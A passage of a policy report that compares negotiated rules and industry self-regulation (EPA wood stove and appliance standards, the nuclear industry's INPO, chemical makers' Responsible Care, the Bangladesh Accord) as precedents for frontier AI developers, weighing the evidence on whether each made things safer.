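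The committee had exempted fireplaces, coal-only stoves and some appliances that draw in a lot of air. Firms used a loophole in the rule to sell large numbers of uncertified wood stoves. According to the Alliance for Green Heat, which promotes cleaner wood heating, EPA disclosed in 2014 that firms were selling about 40,000 of these stoves a year, possibly a third of all wood stove sales. Makers of certified stoves, who had paid to redesign their products, were now competing with firms that had not.

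The limits also went out of date, and by the time of the Congressional Research Service's *EPA's Wood Stove / Wood Heater Regulations* (2014), EPA's review of them was 18 years overdue. EPA tightened them in its *Standards of Performance for New Residential Wood Heaters, New Residential Hydronic Heaters* (2015), which also extended regulation to wood-fired boilers and furnaces. The court settlement had forced EPA to write one rule by a set date, and once EPA had done so, it was no longer under pressure to act. NRDC had also agreed not to press EPA about stoves already in people's homes, which last for decades.

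It's hard to say how much cleaner the air became, because certification tests take place under laboratory conditions that differ from how people burn wood at home. Terry's *Oregon among states suing EPA over wood stove pollution* reports Oregon officials' complaint that EPA has not tested new stoves effectively, and that people who replaced an old stove may therefore still breathe more smoke than the standard allows. Oregon, which had supplied much of the test data for the 1988 rule, sued along with nine other states.

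The makers seem to have been content with the original bargain. Biodiesel Magazine's *Wood Stoves and Washington Lobbyists* reports that most people in the industry acknowledge that the 1988 rule saved it, because states had been setting their own rules. States could still legally set stricter limits, and Washington State later did, but the federal standard was good enough that most states chose not to.

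### Appliance efficiency and the price of preemption

California began setting minimum efficiency standards for refrigerators and other appliances in the 1970s, and several states followed. Congress ordered the Department of Energy to write national standards in 1978, but under President Reagan the department decided that most products needed none. NRDC sued, and in 1985 a federal appeals court overturned that decision. Appliance makers now faced a growing number of state rules, and the department had to start again on the national standards.

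In 1986 appliance makers' trade associations and efficiency advocates, led by NRDC, negotiated a draft law and took it to Congress together. Reagan refused to sign the first version. Congress passed the bill again, and he signed the National Appliance Energy Conservation Act in March 1987.

The manufacturers won preemption, which meant that federal standards would override state standards for the same products. A state could ask for a waiver, but had to show unusual and compelling local needs. In exchange, the advocates got national standards written into the statute, so that the department could not decide against having any. They also got a timetable for reviews, a rule that new standards must save as much energy as is technically feasible and economically justified, and a ban on weakening a standard once the department had set it.

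Preemption is an unusual concession because the public side can make it only once. In 1986, firms wanted a deal because they faced the prospect of more state rules. After 1987 that prospect had mostly gone, and the advocates had to rely on the terms of the Act and on the courts. The department later missed many of its review deadlines. A group of states and NRDC sued in 2005 and obtained a court-supervised timetable the following year. Without legal deadlines to enforce, the advocates would have given up their leverage for a single round of standards.

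Since 2007, the department has been able to adopt a joint proposal faster if it comes from a fair range of interests, including makers, states and efficiency advocates. Makers and advocates agreed on standards for refrigerators, washing machines, dishwashers and other household products in 2010, and on another round in 2023. In 2015, a negotiating group agreed on standards for commercial rooftop air conditioners and furnaces. The department estimated that these would save businesses $167 billion on energy bills over the life of the equipment, more than under any earlier standard. It has estimated that national standards since 1987 will have saved consumers nearly $2 trillion by 2030. Both figures are the regulator's own and depend on guesses about how quickly products would have improved without the standards.

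These agreements met most of the conditions for a standard to hold. Makers gained a single market, advocates could sue, and the law covered every firm that sold the product. Verification was weaker than for stoves because makers mostly certify their products using their own tests, though the department can check them and impose fines.

In May 2025, President Trump signed congressional resolutions cancelling recent efficiency standards for tankless gas water heaters, walk-in coolers and commercial refrigerators. The department also proposed to rescind or loosen standards for other products. The ban on weakening standards gives opponents of these proposals an argument in court, but it cannot bind Congress. Older federal standards still cover the three products whose recent standards were cancelled, so states cannot set stricter ones without a waiver. A later Congress thus took back part of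 what the public side received in 1987 but left the makers' protection from stricter state standards in place.

### Does negotiation work better than ordinary rulemaking?

Agencies have rarely used the formal process. Coglianese counted 35 finished negotiated rules between 1983 and 1996, out of about 47,600 final rules from all federal agencies. EPA wrote 12 of the 35, and most of the debate is about those.

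An earlier study by Cornelius Kerwin and Scott Furlong suggested that negotiation saved EPA 11 months per rule, but it included only four negotiated rules. Coglianese looked at all 12 and found that most of the saving disappeared. The last two rows of the table exclude the two slowest rules on his list.

| EPA rules | Number of rules | Average days to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial rules begun 1986–89 | 150 | 1,108 |
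| Negotiated, first sample | 4 | 778 |
| Negotiated, all completed | 12 | 1,013 |
| Negotiated, counting three unfinished rules as done at the end of 1996 | 15 | 1,129 |
| Negotiated, completed, without the farmworker pesticide rule | 11 | 876 |
| Negotiated, completed, also without the chemical leaks rule | 10 | 781 |

Harter replied in 2000 that Coglianese had used the wrong start and end dates and had counted an abandoned negotiation as a completed one. Freeman and Langbein report that, after correcting for these, Harter put the time saving at about 32%. The table suggests that the result depends heavily on two cases. One party walked out of the farmworker talks, and that rule took almost seven years. Congress rewrote the Clean Air Act while EPA was working on the chemical leaks rule. Without those two, negotiated rules were about 30% faster than the average for ordinary ones. But walkouts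 are a risk of negotiating, and new laws delay ordinary rules too, so it isn't fair to exclude such cases only from the negotiated rules. Coglianese's dates also tend to make negotiation look faster than it is, because they leave out the months an agency spends preparing before it announces the talks.

The figures on lawsuits are just as uncertain. By Coglianese's count, opponents challenged six of EPA's 12 negotiated rules in court, or 50%, compared with 26% of its ordinary rules and 35% of its major ones. If the true rate for negotiated rules were 35%, there would still be about a one in five chance of six or more challenges out of 12. Harter objected that none of the challenged rules matched the text the committee had agreed on. If so, the lawsuits may reflect EPA's changes more than a failure of the negotiations. A committee cannot guarantee its members that the final rule will match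 their agreement.

Supporters of negotiation put more weight on what participants thought of it. Kerwin and Langbein (1995) interviewed 101 people from eight EPA negotiations, including the one on wood stoves. They rated the process 2.1 on average, on a scale from −5 to +5, and nearly 80% said the benefits of taking part outweighed the costs. A second phase added about 50 people from six ordinary rulemakings. Freeman and Langbein, one of whom had helped run the study, conclude from the comparison that negotiation produced more learning, greater satisfaction and rules that participants thought were better.

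The two groups differed less on whether taking part had been worthwhile. In the preliminary results, 85% of those who negotiated said the benefits at least equalled the costs, against 76% of those in ordinary rulemakings, and Coglianese notes that the gap was not statistically significant. The first sample was also weighted towards successful negotiations. Seven of its eight negotiations had reached agreement, only six interviewees came from the one that hadn't, and the researchers had dropped the bitter farmworker case because they had trouble finding people to interview.

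Environmental groups had a harder time than firms. In the first phase, 42% of their representatives found it difficult to decide whether to take part, compared with 23% of business representatives, and none reported having all the information they needed. Freeman and Langbein argue that this did not give business undue influence over the results, since participants saw EPA and big business as the most influential parties in both negotiated and ordinary rulemaking. That is reassuring about negotiation only if ordinary rulemaking was fair, and nobody interviewed the people who would breathe the smoke.

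### Were the deals as demanding as a regulator would have been?

The law professor William Funk, whom Coglianese cites, used the stove rule to argue that negotiation undermines an agency's search for the public interest. A committee looks for a rule all its members can accept, whereas the agency is supposed to work out what is best for everyone.

The stove limits support his argument only modestly. EPA first proposed the limits that Oregon planned to enforce from 1988 and left the 1990 figures open. Measured Oregon's way, the agreed 1990 limits were a quarter lower than Oregon's for catalytic stoves (3 grams an hour instead of 4) and a sixth lower for other stoves (7.5 instead of 9). The deal was therefore stricter than the toughest state rule that makers could point to. EPA might have gone further alone, as it threatened to do in July, but the makers would then have had more reason to sue.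 EPA might also have moved slowly without a court deadline, given how long it took to revise the limits.

The comparison favours the negotiators more clearly for appliances, because the regulator of the early 1980s wanted no standards for most products and the 1987 Act imposed them. Later agreements are harder to judge. The department may adopt a joint proposal only if it meets the same legal test as any other standard, but the test's phrase "economically justified" leaves room for judgement, and officials have little reason to set a stricter standard than one that both manufacturers and advocates have endorsed.

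Doniger himself thought few subjects would suit negotiated rulemaking. He argued that environmental groups will negotiate whenever they have a good prospect of a strict rule, but he found it hard to imagine what would attract industry without the special circumstances of the truck and stove cases. He also persuaded EPA to drop a planned negotiation on where to put radioactive waste, because nobody could say who should represent the people affected.

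Unlike most safety standards, appliance standards can also save buyers more than they add to the price. If a more efficient refrigerator costs $50 extra and cuts the owner's electricity bill by $10 a year, the owner recovers the money in five years and gains from then on. Makers can therefore pass on the cost without leaving most buyers worse off, and advocates can promise voters lower bills as well as less pollution. A cleaner wood stove, by contrast, may save its owner some firewood, but most of the benefit goes to the neighbours. Some appliance buyers do lose, such as people who rarely use the appliance, and landlords may pay for savings that go to their tenants.

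## Nuclear operators and chemical makers: industry programmes after disasters

American nuclear operators and chemical makers each set up their own safety programme after a disaster turned the public against them. Neither industry gave the people living near its plants a vote on the rules. Frontier AI developers have proposed something similar, and the two programmes are useful precedents because they turned out differently. The nuclear programme became strict enough to help end executives' careers, while members of the chemical programme cut their toxic emissions no faster than firms that never joined.

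### How the nuclear institute grades plants

In 1979 part of the reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission that investigated wanted strict federal standards, but it also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". Two months later, in December, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit whose board consists mainly of utilities' chief executives. Every operator of a US nuclear plant belongs to it.

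*Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, 2011), a chapter of the commission's report, describes INPO's methods at a time when 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites. INPO evaluated each site every two years with a team of about 20. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one visit. They studied the plant's data for two weeks, spent two weeks on site, and took another week or two to write up and review their findings. They also watched operators do simulator exercises. INPO avoided checklists because it did not want plants to settle for ticking boxes.

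INPO graded each site from 1 (best) to 5. About 40% got a 1, slightly more got a 2, and 10 to 15% got a 3 or 4. Once a year INPO's president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and showed them every site's grade. Anyone whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At a larger dinner, INPO named only the plants with a 1, an honour that a former chief nuclear officer compared to an Academy Award.

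Utilities also paid less to insure sites that INPO graded well. They insure their plants against damage and lost output through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which could see the grades. It is a mutual company, so utilities share the cost of one another's accidents. A utility that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had arranged equally good oversight, and none had ever tried.

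The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, can close a plant, but INPO cannot. The NRC also does its own inspections. INPO met the NRC four times a year to discuss trends and notified it of serious problems at particular plants. Unlike the private bodies that police US stockbrokers, INPO has no powers delegated by law, so a bad grade hurts only because of how other executives, the insurer and the NRC may respond.

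This kind of checking is expensive. INPO had about 400 staff and a budget of $99 million in 2010, or roughly $950,000 per reactor. It matched industry salaries, which helped it avoid the shortage of expertise common among government inspectors.

### Peach Bottom

Rees (1994), in *Hostages of Each Other*, credits self-regulation with transforming nuclear safety after Three Mile Island. The best-known example is Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by Philadelphia Electric. According to *Changing Business as Usual*, which draws on Rees, INPO reported serious safety problems there from 1984, and its concerns prompted the NRC to shut the plant in 1987. INPO then criticised the company so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs.

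Zack Pate, then INPO's president, gave a different account of the shutdown in a letter to Philadelphia Electric's directors, which a company executive forwarded to the NRC (Austin, 1988). INPO's evaluators had warned the chief executive about declining performance in December 1984. A year later they gave the plant a 5, the grade that is supposed to trigger a shutdown, and Pate called its standards "unacceptably low". Peach Bottom still ran for about another 15 months, and INPO raised the plant's grade to 4 in late 1986.

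The NRC ordered the shutdown on 31 March 1987 because it had received reports that operators were sleeping on shift. The reports came from General Electric engineers whom the company had hired to make the operators more professional. The engineers had first complained to management without success. The NRC already had doubts about the plant and had criticised "a sense of complacency" there in June 1986.

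INPO had more influence once the plant was closed. In December 1987 it asked to see the company's internal investigation. The company refused at first, then let one INPO manager read the papers at its headquarters. Witnesses had described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone there was asleep. In his letter the following month, Pate blamed the company's senior management, which had so far let the plant's own staff take the punishment. He asked the company to send copies to the insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC.

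The affair led to a $1.25 million fine, the largest in the NRC's history, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989). The NRC let the plant restart in April 1989, two years after closing it, when its staff were satisfied that the company had dealt with the "root causes", the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reports.

INPO had therefore identified the trouble more than two years before the shutdown, but private warnings did not make the company fix it. It took whistle-blowers and a public regulator to stop the plant. Afterwards, INPO helped to hold senior managers accountable.

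### Has the institute made plants safer?

American nuclear plants have improved a great deal since INPO began. By 2010 they had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns, and *Changing Business as Usual* reports a sixfold fall in "collective radiation accident rates" since the 1980s. In 2025, 90 of 95 reactors were in the NRC's highest performance category and the other five in the second, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

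It is hard to tell how much of this is due to INPO, because every operator belongs and there are no non-members for comparison. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, point out that this problem is typical of concentrated industries, where almost all firms adopt a programme at the same time. The NRC and the insurers were also inspecting the same plants throughout, and utilities had a commercial reason to improve, since a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down.

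### Responsible Care, a code without penalties

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical makers launched a programme called Responsible Care the following year, and members of the US Chemical Manufacturers Association ratified an American version in October 1989. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and in the industry's own polls, most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another.

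King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe six codes containing more than 100 management practices that members had to follow, on matters such as pollution, plant safety and transport. The codes told firms to keep reducing waste but didn't say by how much, so a firm could in principle comply by using less office paper. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a firm for persistent breaches but had never done so. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association took this approach partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another.

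King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked anyway. They followed 3,606 plants of about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions reports that federal law requires. They weighted each chemical by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same branch of the industry. About 130 of the firms belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

Members were dirtier than comparable firms when the programme began and improved more slowly afterwards. None of King and Lenox's tests showed that membership helped, but the second finding is less certain than the first. The gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant when they allowed for fixed differences between firms, though that test depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period and could easily miss a real effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully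 than other firms, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

The industry's total emissions, weighted for toxicity, still fell by nearly half over the period. Improvement sped up after 1990, but only among non-members, while members kept improving at about the same rate as before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the firms outside it. Membership could also have hidden poor performance, since a dirty firm that joined looked much like a clean one.

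### Fewer accidents but more pollution

Two economists later found that the programme made emissions worse (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*) but made plants safer (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*).

| | Emissions study | Accident study |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 3,278 plants, 1,759 firms | 2,963 plants, 1,867 firms |
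| Years | 1988–2001 | 1988–2001 |
| Main estimate of the programme's effect | 15.9% more pollution, weighted for toxicity | 2.99 fewer accidents per 100 plants a year (69.3% fewer) |
| Alternative estimate | No clear average change; a 7–9% rise in air pollution intensity in some tests (earlier draft) | 0.66 fewer accidents per 100 plants a year |

In both studies, firms chose whether to join the programme. If dirty firms are keener to join, a simple comparison of members with non-members will make the programme look harmful even if it does nothing. The economists therefore looked for something that made a firm more likely to join but had no direct effect on the plant they were studying.

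For emissions, they used conditions at the firm's other plants. In their example, local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. That makes joining cheaper for the whole company, but it should not make a Dow plant in Louisiana any cleaner. The method fails if Dow applies what it learns in New Jersey to Louisiana. For accidents, they used the share of a firm's pollution that came from hazardous air pollutants, which the law already required it to cut. Firms with a high share could meet the programme's pollution code at little extra cost, but equipment that burns off fumes shouldn't prevent falls or explosions.

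A 15.9% increase in pollution would cancel more than three years of progress, since average pollution in the sample was falling by about 4% a year. But the earlier draft of the paper, which covered fewer plants, found no reduction on average. It did find a smaller increase, but only in some of its tests.

The accident figures are less certain. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a set of slides by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran on the same research, defines an accident as an event at work that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. The sample contained 304 of them. Members' plants had more accidents than other plants, 1.59 per 100 plants a year against 1.12, so the estimated fall of 69% depends entirely on how the model corrects for which firms joined. The smaller estimate, which compares plants with similar recorded characteristics, implies that membership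 prevented a little under a third of members' accidents.

The slides also give reasons to doubt the size of the main estimate. It is significant only at the 10% level, and the effect on fatal accidents isn't significant at all. The model estimates that without the programme, members' plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants a year. Its estimate for just the accidents involving process safety or breaches of the programme's codes is higher, at 6.70. The rate for a subset of accidents can't exceed the rate for all of them, so at least one of these estimates must be badly wrong. Both methods still show a fall in accidents.

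One explanation for the split is that firms improved where they, rather than their neighbours, would have borne the loss. An explosion wrecks the firm's own equipment and raises its insurance and legal bills. Even the smaller estimate implies savings of $180 million a year across members' plants. Toxic emissions mostly harm people outside the plant, and some of the chemicals were unregulated, so a firm gained little by cutting them. The firm's own gain from a safety measure, which corresponds to the developer's b defined earlier, was large for accidents and small for emissions.

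The economists add a second explanation, that the cost, C, also differed. Managers can prevent many accidents by being more attentive, and workers have good reason to cooperate, whereas cutting emissions often means buying new equipment or redesigning a production process. Separating the two explanations would require comparing harms that cost about the same to prevent but fall on different people, and neither study does this. The accident study counts injuries at work, so it also can't show whether neighbours became safer. Its results are consistent with bargaining theory's prediction that firms facing no threat will offer only what already pays for itself.

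### The move to outside certification

The programme required no outside certification before 2002 and made it mandatory in 2005. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King, one of the two researchers behind the 2000 study, says, citing a federal report, that their work played a direct part in the reform.

Certification has not had a clear effect on accidents. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, compared members' plants with others before and after the change, using data on 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010, and found no statistically significant difference in how likely or severe accidents were. Serious accidents are rare, so a study of this size could miss a modest improvement. The codes may also be part of the reason. If a code requires only that a plant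 have a procedure, an auditor can confirm that the procedure exists without learning whether the plant is safe.

### Why the nuclear programme was stricter

Nuclear operators depended on one another's safety to an unusual degree, which is why Rees titled his book *Hostages of Each Other*. After Three Mile Island, utilities finished many of the reactors they had already started, but the NRC approved no new ones for construction until 2012. The accident therefore hurt utilities that had done nothing wrong, and each had good reason to worry about the worst-run plant in the country.

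Chemical makers shared a reputation too, but they could protect it without making their plants cleaner. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that an accident at one chemical firm harmed other firms more after Bhopal, but that this harm shrank once the industry had Responsible Care. That was good for members, but it also gave them less reason to police one another. King and Lenox contrast chemical makers with fishermen, who can't fix overfishing by improving public opinion. A kinder reading is that outsiders were right to worry less, if members really were having fewer accidents.

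The nuclear industry was also small enough for its chief executives to meet in one room, and all of them belonged to INPO. The chemical association's roughly 180 members produced most of the industry's output, but most chemical firms were not members. Regulation limited competition between nuclear utilities, so one could help another run its reactor better without losing customers. Chemical companies compete with each other and have trade secrets to protect. When the oil spill inquiry considered a body like INPO for offshore drilling, the head of the federal drilling regulator warned that companies might not want competitors' inspectors to see confidential technology.

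INPO also had a narrower job than the chemical association, which ran Responsible Care but was also the industry's lobby, founded to protect its members from harmful regulation. *Changing Business as Usual* describes the effect of the same combination in the oil industry, where the American Petroleum Institute both lobbied and wrote safety standards. Company officials told the inquiry that the institute's standards had drifted towards the "lowest common denominator", meaning rules that almost every operator could already meet.

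Nuclear operators also faced penalties. A bad grade embarrassed a chief executive in front of 25 others and raised the utility's insurance premiums. The NRC, which Rees has called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", stood behind both penalties. INPO's inspectors answered to the industry as a whole, but no single utility controlled them. Chemical makers could improve their reputation and had some fear of new laws, but for the programme's first decade or more no independent body checked on them and the association expelled no one. With only two programmes to compare, we can't tell how much each of these differences mattered.

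### Grades the public cannot see

Neither programme gave the people it was meant to protect any power over its rules. Chemical makers asked panels of plant neighbours for advice, and one of Responsible Care's codes encouraged firms to listen to the surrounding community, but the panels could not vote on a code or penalise a firm. People living near nuclear plants could not read INPO's reports. INPO gave its safety reports to the NRC on condition that the NRC would not release them without its consent, according to *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nrc*, a summary of the case. The Critical Mass Energy Project, part of the campaign group Public Citizen, requested the reports from the NRC under the Freedom of Information Act. In August 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could keep them secret, according to ELR's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992).

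The argument for secrecy is that it makes people franker. Plant staff might hide mistakes from evaluators if they expected newspapers to report them, and utilities might spend their time disputing grades instead of fixing plants. Pate's letter criticising Philadelphia Electric was unusually blunt, and he marked it private and confidential.

But secrecy also makes it hard to know whether anyone acts on the warnings. Public Citizen compared 56 INPO reports with the NRC's assessments of the same plants. Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections* says the group concluded that the NRC had failed to address issues INPO raised in all eight areas the reports covered. The Union of Concerned Scientists, another campaign group, has questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it. At Peach Bottom, people lived for more than a year near a plant with INPO's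 lowest or second-lowest grade, and only the company and a few insiders knew.

The public now has more reason to want those grades. In March 2026 the NRC voted to streamline its inspections, citing the industry's improved performance and a presidential executive order. The vote, changes made in 2025 and proposed security changes together reduce baseline inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). INPO's evaluations will make up a larger share of the remaining checks, and if its grading becomes more lenient, outsiders will have no direct way to find out.

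## The Bangladesh Accord: a binding contract on factory safety

Clothing brands also relied on private inspections and kept the results to themselves. On 24 April 2013 Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed and killed 1,134 people, most of them women who made clothes for foreign brands. Auditors had visited at least two of its factories. ECCHR's *More for show than safety* says TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, audited one of them a few months before the collapse. According to the Clean Clothes Campaign, a network of labour rights groups, TÜV's auditors said the building was of "good construction quality", and Bureau Veritas overlooked obvious building violations at another factory there.

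These were social audits, short visits to check working conditions against a code of conduct, not engineering surveys. *Oversight and accountability in the social auditing industry* (Terwindt and Armstrong, 2019) found that oversight of auditors and sanctions for bad audits were limited. Even an audit that found hazards might not protect workers. After a fire killed 21 workers at the Garib & Garib factory in 2010, some brands said they had already noticed the dangers and stopped ordering. According to *The History behind the Bangladesh Fire and Safety Accord* (Clean Clothes Campaign and Maquila Solidarity Network, 2013), they had not told other buyers or the authorities, so the factory stayed open.

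### The same contract before and after the collapse

Labour groups had proposed a contract on fire safety two years before Rana Plaza. In April 2011 they met about a dozen large retailers and fashion labels in Dhaka to discuss the contract, which would make companies report fire hazards publicly, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Major retailers failed to agree on fire safety* (2012). Walmart and Gap replied that it was "not financially feasible" for brands to pay for repairs at 4,500 factories, according to minutes cited in Bloomberg News' *Wal-Mart Nixed Paying Bangladesh Suppliers to Fight Fire* (2012).

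PVH, which owns Tommy Hilfiger and Calvin Klein, signed a version in March 2012, and the German retailer Tchibo followed in September. The agreement needed four major buyers to take effect. No others signed over the next seven months, even after a fire at the Tazreen factory killed 112 workers in November.

Brands and unions reached the Accord less than three weeks after the Rana Plaza collapse. They met in Geneva on 29 April, but their joint drafting committee soon stalled. On 5 May the global union federations IndustriALL and UNI sent brands their own text and gave them ten days to accept it. H&M, the largest buyer of Bangladeshi clothes, agreed on 13 May, and almost forty other companies followed within days.

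The text was close to the one that brands had been refusing. The unions made concessions, such as letting brands choose how to help with repair costs, but the commitment also grew from two years to five. The biggest change was in what brands faced if they refused. In 2012, a brand could refuse and carry on with its own audits, as nearly all its competitors were doing. By May 2013, it risked public blame for the next collapse, and after H&M signed, it could no longer say that the industry's biggest buyer had refused too. Tazreen had killed a tenth as many people and led to no new signatures, so a disaster may have to be exceptionally large to have this effect.

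### What the brands signed

Under the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013), unions and companies each held up to three seats on a steering committee. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, supplied a neutral chair. The committee could decide by majority vote, so the companies needed the chair's support to outvote the unions.

The committee appointed a safety inspector who could not also work for a brand, union or factory, and the committee could not interfere with inspections or hold back reports. The inspector had two weeks to send findings to the factory's managers, its worker representatives and the brands, and six weeks at most to publish them. Brands then had to make the factory carry out repairs by fixed dates and keep paying its workers for up to six months if it closed for the work. If a factory refused, the brands buying from it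 had to warn it and eventually stop buying.

Brands also promised to negotiate prices or other terms that would make the repairs affordable. They could lend money, invest jointly with the owner, find a donor or pay directly. For the first two years, they would keep ordering at least as much from their main suppliers as before, as long as the business remained viable.

The contract was legally binding, unlike almost all the voluntary agreements that Glachant discussed. Unions could take a brand to the steering committee, which had 21 days to decide, and either side could then appeal to binding arbitration. Courts in the brand's home country could enforce the result. The unions could not have relied on Bangladeshi law in the same way, because the country's inspectors announced their visits in advance and could take three years to return to a factory with violations.

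This was possible because the beneficiaries were identifiable. They worked in factories on a published list and could complain to the inspector or refuse unsafe work. Unlike people who breathe a neighbour's wood smoke, they also had global unions to sign a contract for them. But the workers' own organisations were weak. Boudreau's *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* cites a US Senate report that called collective bargaining in the sector "virtually nonexistent". The workers' leverage probably came mostly from abroad, where the brands had customers and reputations to lose.

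The Accord therefore met most of the conditions for a demanding standard: brands gained from signing, unions had leverage, an independent inspector checked the factories, and both factories and brands faced sanctions. Brands faced little threat of regulation, but public anger put pressure on them instead. Boudreau estimates that the Accord and a rival programme together oversaw only 60–70% of the sector. Small subcontractors, where conditions were generally worst, were the hardest to reach.

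### Who paid for the repairs

Brands paid for the inspections and training in proportion to how much they produced in Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year each for five years. Factory owners mostly paid for the repairs themselves, while buyers kept pressing them for lower prices, according to *The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers* (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2020). Shoppers therefore probably paid little of the cost.

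Factory owners had no vote on the steering committee, only a place on its advisory board. This made agreement easier, because the brands were committing their suppliers to spend more than the brands would spend themselves.

In 2016 IndustriALL and UNI took two brands to arbitration. The disputes were over whether the brands had made suppliers finish repairs on time and given them terms they could afford, according to IndustriALL's *Settlement reached with global fashion brand in Bangladesh Accord arbitration*. In September 2017 the tribunal ruled that it could hear both cases but kept the brands' names secret, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018). One brand settled in December 2017 and the other in January 2018, two months before the planned hearing.

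The second brand agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories, and $300,000 to a union fund, IndustriALL reports. The repair money is at most about $13,000 per factory. Because both brands settled, the tribunal never ruled on how much help a brand must give to make repairs "financially feasible". The unions' lawyers worked for free, according to IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases*. Without this free legal work, the threat of arbitration would have been much less credible.

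### The brands that refused to sign

Several large American retailers stayed out of the Accord because, Boudreau writes, they objected to the unions' role and to binding arbitration. Walmart called its governance and dispute rules "unnecessary to achieve fire and safety goals", according to ISHN's *Walmart, other retailers refuse to sign Bangladesh factory safety pact*. In July 2013 Walmart, Gap and others set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. Two labour groups, the International Labor Rights Forum and the Worker Rights Consortium, responded the same day with *Labor Rights Watchdogs Call Walmart/Gap Plan a Sham* (2013). The Accord's membership and worker figures below come from *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*, a history by its successor, the International Accord.

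| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 220 by July 2015 | 29 |
| Workers covered | Over 2 million | 1.21 million |
| Control | Equal seats for unions and brands | Member companies |
| Penalty for a factory that would not comply | Its buyers had to stop ordering | All members suspended it |
| Could unions enforce the brands' promises? | Yes, through arbitration | No |

The Alliance was stricter than the label "sham" suggests. It suspended 179 factories over its life, when its members were using between 600 and 700. Its telephone helpline for workers continued after the Alliance ended and now covers 860 factories, according to FashionUnited's *How useful are grievance mechanisms for garment workers?*. The Accord could also punish factories, and unlike the Alliance it gave unions a way to punish brands.

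The Alliance closed at the end of 2018, as planned, and 22 of its 29 members joined a successor called Nirapon. Ahsan and Iqbal (2025) report in *Does social compliance lead to export upgrading?* that Nirapon left Bangladesh in 2021, but Boudreau describes it as still operating in mid-2023. Researchers have mostly studied the Accord and the Alliance together, so it's hard to say whether union control made individual factories safer.

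### Did the factories become safer?

By October 2018 inspectors had found more than 122,000 safety violations in Accord factories and confirmed repairs to about 90% of them, according to FashionUnited's *Remembering Rana Plaza*, an essay by a Bangladeshi manufacturer. Textalks' *International Accord reaches 300 brands as Pakistan safety programme expands* reports that by the end of August 2026 they had made almost 294,000 findings, and average repair progress was 81%. The lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that factories became less careful, because inspectors keep finding new problems and now check boilers too. Hundreds of factories still have hazards to fix. The figures also don't weight findings by severity, so a missing exit sign and a cracked column each count as one.

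Deaths are a better measure. At least four fires or collapses killed more than 20 garment workers each between February 2010 and April 2013. Clean Clothes Campaign's *A history of negligence* reports no mass-casualty fires or collapses in Accord factories from then until at least 2021. If those factories had accounted for 40% of the earlier risk, we would expect about four such disasters in eight years at the earlier rate, and the chance of none would be about 2%. The early 2010s may have been unusually bad, but even at half that rate the chance would be only about 14%. Other reforms happened at the same time, so we can't credit the Accord with all of the improvement.

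The campaign's claim does not mention explosions. The Accord began piloting boiler checks only after a boiler exploded at the Multifabs factory in 2017, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Failing workers by design*.

The only randomised evidence concerns one part of the Alliance's programme. Bangladesh requires factories to have safety committees of workers and managers, but many ignored the rule. Boudreau randomly chose 41 of 84 factories for early training and six months of close monitoring of their committees. After about five months, these factories scored 0.16 standard deviations higher than the others on a safety index, roughly enough to move an average factory from the 50th percentile to the 56th. In factories with clinic records, the share of workers visiting the clinic fell by 15–16%. Wages and employment did not fall.

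By the final visit, about five months later, the difference in safety was no longer statistically significant, and only the better-managed factories had clearly improved. All 84 factories were already in the Alliance's building safety programme, so the experiment can't show how much the repairs achieved.

Bossavie, Cho and Heath (2023) used national labour surveys to study the wider effects, comparing garment workers with other workers, in the main garment districts and elsewhere, before and after the collapse. Working conditions improved by 0.80 standard deviations and wages rose by about 10%, although the government also raised the garment sector's minimum wage in December 2013. In their 2020 draft, which used a different comparison group, women's wages were 20% higher in late 2013 but 25% lower by 2016. Conditions improved under both methods, but the effect on wages depends on which method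 is right.

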